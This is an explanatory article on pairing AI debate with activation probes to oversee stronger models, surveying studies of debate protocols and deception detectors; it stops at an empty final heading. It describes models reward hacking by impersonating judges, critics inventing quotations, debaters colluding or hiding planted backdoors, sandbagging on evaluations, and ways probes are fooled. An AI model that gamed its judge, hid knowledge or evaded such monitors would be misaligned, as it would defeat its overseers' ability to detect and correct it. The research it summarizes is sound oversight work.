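# Combining AI debate with probes on model internals to oversee stronger models

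## What are debate and internal probes, and why combine them?

Debate and internal probes are two ways to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot check unaided. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a model is deceiving its reader, from the numbers the model's neural network computes while it processes text. A hybrid design gives the supervisor both the arguments and the probe's predictions.

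### A judge who cannot check the answer

AI companies steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

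The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale if a company asks a strong model to rewrite the program that handles customer logins. The model returns 40,000 lines of code and a statement that only the owner can get into an account. An engineer has one afternoon to accept or reject the work. She can understand any fifty lines she picks, but she doesn't have time to read all 40,000, and her tests will catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. The statement may be true, it may be wrong because the model overlooked a flaw, or the model may have planted a way in and be hiding it. The engineer sees the same code and the same statement in each case.

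### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to help such a judge by giving the model an opponent. Applied to the login program, their game runs as follows:

1. Two debaters, A and B, receive the question: can anyone but the owner get into an account?
2. Each states an answer. A answers no and B answers yes.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. B points out that the password-reset function accepts codes that have expired. A replies that another function deletes expired codes. B answers that the deletion runs only once a day, so an old code works for hours.
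4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

The engineer began with 40,000 lines and now has to check two short functions. Irving and colleagues pictured all the possible arguments about a question as a tree, with a debate following a single path through it. Each debater steers toward the other's weakest point, so if both are strong, the result on that one path is evidence about the whole tree. They compared this to Go, where an amateur can learn which of two professionals is better by counting the score at the end of a game. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, compares the judge to a jury that hears expert witnesses.

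Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, offers a supporting analogy. Let q be the question and H a judge who can carry out any quick check. If a single system gives the judge a supporting statement x, she can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which is higher in the hierarchy of difficulty. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to come near it.

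For real systems, the proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty should be the best strategy for both debaters once training has settled. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. Debate can also be limited to training, since users can stop after step 2 once the debaters have learned to answer honestly. Irving and colleagues treated this claim as a hypothesis and first tested it on a toy problem, in which a classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, whereas a debater who argues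 in words can make things up. It can also build an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this last problem still has no good solution.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test what the opponent contributes to debate, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, but no opponent objects. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, intending this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is right. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

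Michael and colleagues had people, including members of a university debate team, play every role. The questions were about short stories that the judges could not read. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference disappeared, perhaps because the model was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

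Consultancy may be too weak a baseline, however. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as both debaters and judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. They suspected that much of the lead came from assigning consultants wrong answers to defend. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate brought little or no gain over a weak judge answering alone.

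A later experiment removed the handicap and came close to the login case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic could then agree or disagree, and a weaker model accepted or rejected the solution. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. In three of the five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairings is a small sample, but the mixed results fit those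 of other studies, including the finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Training on a weak judge's labels

A different response to the judge's problem leaves the judge as weak as before. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it becomes more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered:

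PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that favoured confident predictions. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had reached a PGR of 0.97 on small open models, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers, though according to The Decoder the gain vanished in production. Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels relies on latent knowledge, which is what a model represents internally but does not say. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the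 user asked. If so, a supervisor might try to read that knowledge directly.

### What a probe computes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, for each word or piece of a word, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe takes one such list, h, and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The probe is linear because it only multiplies by weights and adds before applying σ. It needs access to the model's internals (white-box access), while debate can work from the text alone (black-box).

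The weights are learned from labelled examples, with y = 1 for a deceptive response and y = 0 for an honest one. Logistic regression, the baseline method in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), finds the w and b that minimize the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all the examples. The loss on an example grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. A simpler method sets w to the average activations on deceptive responses minus the average on honest ones.

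What a probe detects depends largely on where its training labels come from. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The statement was the same in both cases, and they cut off its last five word pieces so that the probe could not learn whether the finished statement was true, only the effect of the instruction. They concluded that such a probe picks up an intent to deceive. However, an instruction to play a deceiver may leave different traces in the model than unprompted deceit does. The probe's accuracy also varies a great deal with the kind of lie.

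### Measuring a probe's errors

A probe produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that trigger the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that do.

| Threshold | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
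|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5. The six answers above form nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

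A probe with a high AUROC can still give a judge mostly false alarms when few answers are deceptive. If 10 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, a probe with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 flags 8 of the deceptive answers and 99 of the honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

### The claim and the speaker

Debate and probes are worth combining because they provide different information. Debate helps a judge evaluate the claim itself. In the login example, B's objection directs the engineer to two functions, and she can check whether an expired code works. A probe measures whether A's activations, as it wrote its assurance, resembled those of a model that intended to deceive.

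If A made an honest mistake, the probe has nothing to detect, and only B's argument can expose the flaw. If A planted a backdoor and hid it too well for B to find, A wins the debate, and a high probe score may be the engineer's only warning. The score would not show her where to look, and it could be a false alarm. The score would also be hard to interpret if the rules had assigned A the wrong answer, because A would then be arguing for a falsehood on instruction. Probes probably work better with a format like that of Elasky and colleagues, in which each model argues for its own view.

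Irving and colleagues suggested combining the two in 2018, when they proposed AI debate. Each debater could see the other's activations from earlier turns, which the researchers expected to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". The judge would still hear only the arguments. The researchers did not test this idea, and none of the experiments described above gave a judge both arguments and probe readings.

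### Where the research money should go

Given debate's uneven results, one proposal is to devote fewer resources to it and more to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which includes work on probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supports the interpretability side. It argues that black-box monitoring has structural limitations and looks to models' internal representations for a better way to detect deception.

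Other researchers plan to use both. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau paired a scalable oversight objective for training with white-box tools that search for inputs on which the model would behave badly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies already combine scalable oversight with white-box and black-box monitoring, but that he knew of no strong argument that this will be enough.

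Debate and interpretability tools such as probes may be complements, meaning that each is more useful when the other is present. If so, poor results from debate alone are weak evidence about how well debate works with a probe, and cutting funding for one could make spending on the other less effective. A funder who moves money from debate to interpretability because debate has disappointed is treating them as substitutes, each less useful alongside the other.

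## What can a judge still miss after hearing a debate?

Adding a probe to a debate makes sense only if the probe can give the judge information that the debaters cannot or will not. A false answer may survive a debate because neither debater finds the flaw, because one finds it but doesn't disclose it, or because the judge ignores a good objection. Theorists have worked mainly on what the debaters can find, while most of the 2026 experiments concern how the judge uses those findings.

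### Arguments that nobody can refute

The best-known failure of debate, called the obfuscated arguments problem, appeared in experiments with people. Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Barnes kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one that none of her changes stopped. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument for a false answer, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one replied that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

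*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, contains a mathematical example. In it, debater A claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, but N is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that N is not prime. The test does not produce the factors, and nobody knows a fast method that does. A divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Debater B knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. B picks a range, A divides it into ten again, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge checks that number and finds that, as A said, it does not divide N.

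The judge cannot solve this by ruling against every argument in which the opponent suspects a hidden mistake, because true answers often need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent could defeat them by claiming the same suspicion. In the login example, B might suspect that the 40,000 lines contain a way in but fail to find one, whether or not it exists. The 2018 theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly.

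### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a game in which B no longer has to find the mistake. A is the prover and B the estimator:

1. A answers yes or no, and B gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A splits the question into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. B gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. A picks one claim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low.
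5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, A earns a reward if B's earlier probability was wrong in the direction A named, judged by B's new estimates or, in the last round, by the person's verdict. The reward is proportional to the size of the error, and B loses the same amount.

Suppose one of A's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. B can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 0.1. If A hides the flaw again one level down, the error falls to at most 0.01. A therefore gains very little from obfuscation, and B never has to locate the flaw.

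The guarantee depends on two conditions. An honest A must be able to answer every smaller claim it introduces, and the argument must be stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on just a few claims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε whenever each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all of q claims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is q. The computation B needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so A can introduce only a few claims at a time.

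In March 2026, Irving said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*) that a paper from the previous year on obfuscated arguments had a flaw and that a revision would be out soon. He did not name the paper, but the description fits *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which was revised in July 2026. The revision corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which a footnote attributes to the way the preprint defined stability.

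The corrected theorem still leaves the problem of finding stable arguments. The 2025 version suggested supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that share one faulty dataset count as little more than one. The researchers pointed out this weakness themselves, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* discusses it in a post that its author had not had checked by anyone in the field. Training models to play the game is also hard. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still describe the outcome as misaligned incentives.

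### How many human judgments a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces prover-estimator debate with a simpler game for the same class of problems. One debater, A, splits a claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If the other, B, can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in individual claims, A loses immediately. Otherwise B picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate moves on to that claim.

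B can pick a claim at random, without knowing which one is false. Suppose A says that two thirds of the published papers support some conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers A counted as support are then miscounted, so a random pick exposes A with a probability of at least 1/4, which is 1/ρ. Over d levels of splitting, the probability is at least 1/ρ^d, and the debaters can repeat the game until they are almost sure to expose a false answer. For every question, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions.

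Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Such a protocol can use a person's decisions about small claims, but not any knowledge of how she reaches them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, it needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments to reach a reliable verdict. The theorem does not concern access to the debating models' internals, so it is not an argument for or against probes. In pure mathematics, protocols that can use the internal workings of the corresponding black box are much more powerful, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could work for human judgment, because it would require "read[ing] the code" behind it.

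The login program is a bad case for both protocols. The statement that only the owner can get into an account is true only if every part of the program is safe. If the engineer divides the 40,000 lines into 800 pieces of 50 lines, ρ is 800 and the bound requires on the order of 800 checks, which is hardly better than reading everything. If she sets a stricter limit on sensitivity, B can object and A loses even when the program is safe. Debate still saves her time if B can find the fault by itself, but then she depends on B's skill rather than on the theorem.

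### When a critic helps a weak judge

Experiments with current models have hardly tested the obfuscation problem, because the debates are too short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. On The Cognitive Revolution, he raised a related doubt about a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. Debaters in that experiment quoted from a story that the judge could not read, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Honest debaters kept winning when the researchers turned the software off, even though dishonest debaters could then invent quotations. Irving suspected that the models were bad at plausible lies, were inclined to tell the truth, or revealed that they were lying. Debate may therefore look safer in such tests than it would be with a skilled and determined liar.

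The experiments of Elasky and colleagues, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, show when a judge makes use of a critic, but the mixed results do not reveal how capable a judge must be to do so. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, yet it gained 14 points from the critic. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing measurable. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

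The three successful pairings differed from the other two in how much better the critic was than the judge at spotting errors and in how much the judge checked for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 78 to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Adding a critic lowered this rate for gpt-oss-20B from 67–82% to 16–31%. Because the two differences always appeared together, the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

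Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. For a company that wants one verdict per answer, a single independent critique is cheaper. Long debates might still help more if the models argued better over many turns.

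### Debate as a training signal

Training debaters on the judge's verdicts tests the judge far harder than a single conversation does. A model rewarded for every accepted answer will find what the judge wrongly accepts and produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a variant of RLHF in which an AI model replaces the human raters.

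The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged whether each final answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

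Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or an imaginary critic in its solutions, and it did so in about 90% of them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy on new problems was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a company without correct answers to compare against could not tell when to stop training.

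The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited its statements to 150 words or fewer. They expect debate training to lead players to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution, used bold type, and easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a turn to reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections. The starting model in that experiment had already mastered most of the problems, which may explain the difference.

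In a side experiment relevant to the case for probes, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. A model can therefore recognize an error and still fail to convince the judge of it through argument.

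### Judges who respond to style

Human judges have weaknesses too. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) wrote debates about four detective stories with the help of language models. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a persuasive device: logical fallacies, professional jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which gives undue weight to the information that came first. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

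The devices moved people's choices toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers gave them equally often to the truthful and the mistaken side, so the shift reflects style rather than truth. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers had discarded any debate in which the device failed to sway at least one of six AI judges, so the average applies only to devices selected because they seemed to work. Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used a device, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

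Speaking order made a larger difference. People named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so some of this difference may come from two stories being harder than the other two.

A more capable judge may do better. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models the way chess players are rated, both for general ability and for skill in debate and three other oversight games. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if a chain of trusted models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, spanned a gap of 400 rating points, which in chess means the stronger player wins about ten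 games out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, with lower rates for larger gaps. The debate estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### True statements with a hidden purpose

A judge who reaches the correct verdict can still form other beliefs that the debate did not test. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then reaches the right verdict about safety, but also comes to believe something about blame that nobody has challenged.

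Holland and colleagues showed mathematically how this could work in a protocol where A reports a long series of probabilities and B may challenge any of them. A raises every estimate by a small amount Δ if the hidden hypothesis is true and lowers every estimate by Δ if the hypothesis is false. Each shift is too small for a challenge to succeed, so A's chance of winning hardly changes. But over T rounds, the information the judge receives about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²·T, until it is practically complete. If A halves Δ, it needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount of information.

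A partial remedy is to let B challenge the average error over many recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a constant shift remains. With this rule, an honest A still wins at least three times in five, and an A that shifts its estimates by more than a certain amount wins at most once in 150. However, the judge has to do more checking, and the rule catches only a steady shift in one direction. It would not stop a debater from selectively presenting true evidence, as in the bridge example. The argument is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that trained debaters behave this way.

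### Which gaps could a reading of internals fill?

Probing a model's internals can help only where some model has the information the judge lacks. The sorting of failures below is based on how each one arises, not on tests of probes.

Probes are most promising when a debater knows that its claim is false. In the prime number example, A argues that N is prime even though it has run the Miller–Rabin test and knows that N is not. A probe might detect that knowledge. It could not reveal which range contains a factor, because A does not know, but the judge only needs to know whether N is prime. A probe might likewise detect that a debater knows about a hidden backdoor in the login program.

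Debaters can also conceal what they know by colluding. B may have noticed the backdoor and decided not to mention it, and a judge who sees no objections cannot tell whether B is hiding a fault or the program has none. The danger is greater when both debaters are copies of one model, as in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, because copies may share the same aims. A probe on B's internals could show that B recognized the fault. Probes could also help a critic who is right but unconvincing, by giving the judge independent evidence that the critic believes its objection.

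A debater that has a hidden purpose but says only true things is harder to catch than one that lies, because a probe that detects false statements won't flag it. The judge would need a tool that detects what the debater is trying to achieve.

Probes on a model's internals don't directly correct the judge's own failings. A person who favours the first speaker, or a model that repeats objections without checking them, will still do so when shown probe results. Probes also can't reveal a flaw that no model has noticed. If A makes an honest mistake and B overlooks it, the engineer can find the mistake only through a better critic, a better test or her own reading of the code.

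## What can a probe tell a judge about a model, and how reliably?

Even when a debater knows something the judge does not, a high probe score may mean that the claim is false, that the model believes it is false, that the model intends to mislead its reader, or merely that the text is about deception.

### Truth, belief, intent and topic

In the login example, model A tells the engineer that only the owner can get into an account. A could make that statement in at least five situations:

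| Situation | Is the claim false? | Does A believe it is false? | Does A intend to deceive? | Is the text about deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A overlooked a flaw | Yes | No | No | No |
| A planted a backdoor and is hiding it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A planted a backdoor, but it doesn't work | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A is playing a dishonest contractor in a security drill, at the engineer's request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
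| A is explaining, correctly, how the program stops fraudsters | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe cannot settle the debate, because the judge has to decide whether the claim is false, and activations reflect only what the model has computed. Even a probe trained on true and false statements detects, at best, which of them the model takes to be true. If A's backdoor doesn't work, a probe for belief or intent flags a statement that happens to be true.

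Researchers usually say that a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. To establish what it believes, they ask the same question in a setting that gives it no reason to lie. Intent is harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to change what the other players believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that researchers have enough clear examples of intentional deception to test a detector on.

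### High scores in the first tests

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two sets of examples. One paired simple facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other contained short role-playing scenarios in which a character either tells the truth or deceives somebody. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one test the model traded shares on an inside tip and hid this from its boss, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

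The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

In a replication, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected an error in the released code, which lowered the catch rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The code had set the threshold from the scores of individual word pieces, pooled across all the ordinary chats, instead of first averaging the scores within each response as the published method specified. The error does not affect the AUROC figures.

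It is also unclear what the probe detected. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the original experiments, later raised this problem with Smith and Nanda. The insider-trading test tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may treat the exchange as fiction and not be trying to deceive anyone. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and added stage directions about its own posture. Smith and colleagues also warn that today's models tend to write out their deceptive plans. If researchers label responses by looking for such plans, a probe can score well by detecting words about deception but miss lies that the model doesn't spell out. The same weakness can cause false alarms. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier probes sometimes flagged harmless creative writing.

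### Changing the style or the kind of lie

A probe may learn the style of its training examples along with the deception in them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when Kumar changed the style of the text. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the probe's average back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles it had not seen. Kumar therefore attributes the collapse to narrow training data, not to the probe's simple design or the model's size.

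Varied styles do not solve the problem of unfamiliar lies. Kumar also found that probes trained on one kind of deception failed on others because different kinds leave different patterns in the activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested a logistic probe on a model from Mistral. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a persuasion game, but only 0.13 when the model denied having dangerous knowledge, which means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A new probe trained on labelled examples from the dangerous-knowledge test reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies. Reversing the old probe's scores would also have helped, but knowing to do that would have required labelled lies of the same kind.

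One response is to build a separate probe for each kind of lie. In experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the earlier method, while choosing the best probe for each test after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. A judge would have to know what kind of lie to expect before choosing a probe. The results also may not carry over to other models. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on a broad set of models, typical performance fell slightly.

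### Obedience mistaken for honesty

Role-play shows how a probe can score well for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers compared the characters' false answers with the same models' true answers as ordinary assistants. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested did well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

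In that comparison, however, a probe could identify the false answers from the instruction alone. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the character's instructions. The score of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on paired instructions then fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The score of a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

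A smaller test helps explain the drop. The researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong answer as more truthful. Models normally learn to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time, so a probe meant to measure honesty can easily measure instruction-following instead.

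This confusion matters for debate because a probe that detects disobedience would give a reassuring score to a debater that follows the rules by arguing for a falsehood it was assigned. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test debaters, but their setup with characters is similar.

Better training data helped a lot. The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the true and false answers given under the same instructions, and 1.0 on the bracket test, which resembles what they had trained it for. They expect other misleading cues remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 on the characters.

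### Lies that a model learned in training

In most of these tests, something in the prompt leads the model to lie, while the planted backdoor would come from aims the model acquired in training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared the two. Across 31 open models, detectors tended to be better at catching prompted lies in more capable models, which is encouraging for oversight of strong systems.

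They then trained models to hide things. One model assumed that every user was female. It used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On models like this, the balanced accuracy of the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work fell from a typical 0.85 to 0.52, and that of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came from a threshold that didn't suit the new conditions.

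An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The comparison favoured it, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This was hard to avoid, because testing a lie detector requires first showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Tests therefore leave out lies that no existing method can confirm.

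The labels that do exist are often doubtful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels. The detectors in that paper were whole language models trained to recognize lies, not probes, but they failed in a similar way. Their AUROC fell from 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones.

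Methods that read only the text can also detect lies well. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached an AUROC of 0.926 from text alone and 0.945 with access to the models' internals. The organizers' probes scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on the harder of the two datasets. EleutherAI's text-only method had a small trusted model answer each question itself and then check the suspect model's claims using its own knowledge. The engineer cannot rely on such a check for 40,000 lines that neither she nor her trusted model can follow, so a working probe would be most useful there.

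### Questions that nobody can label

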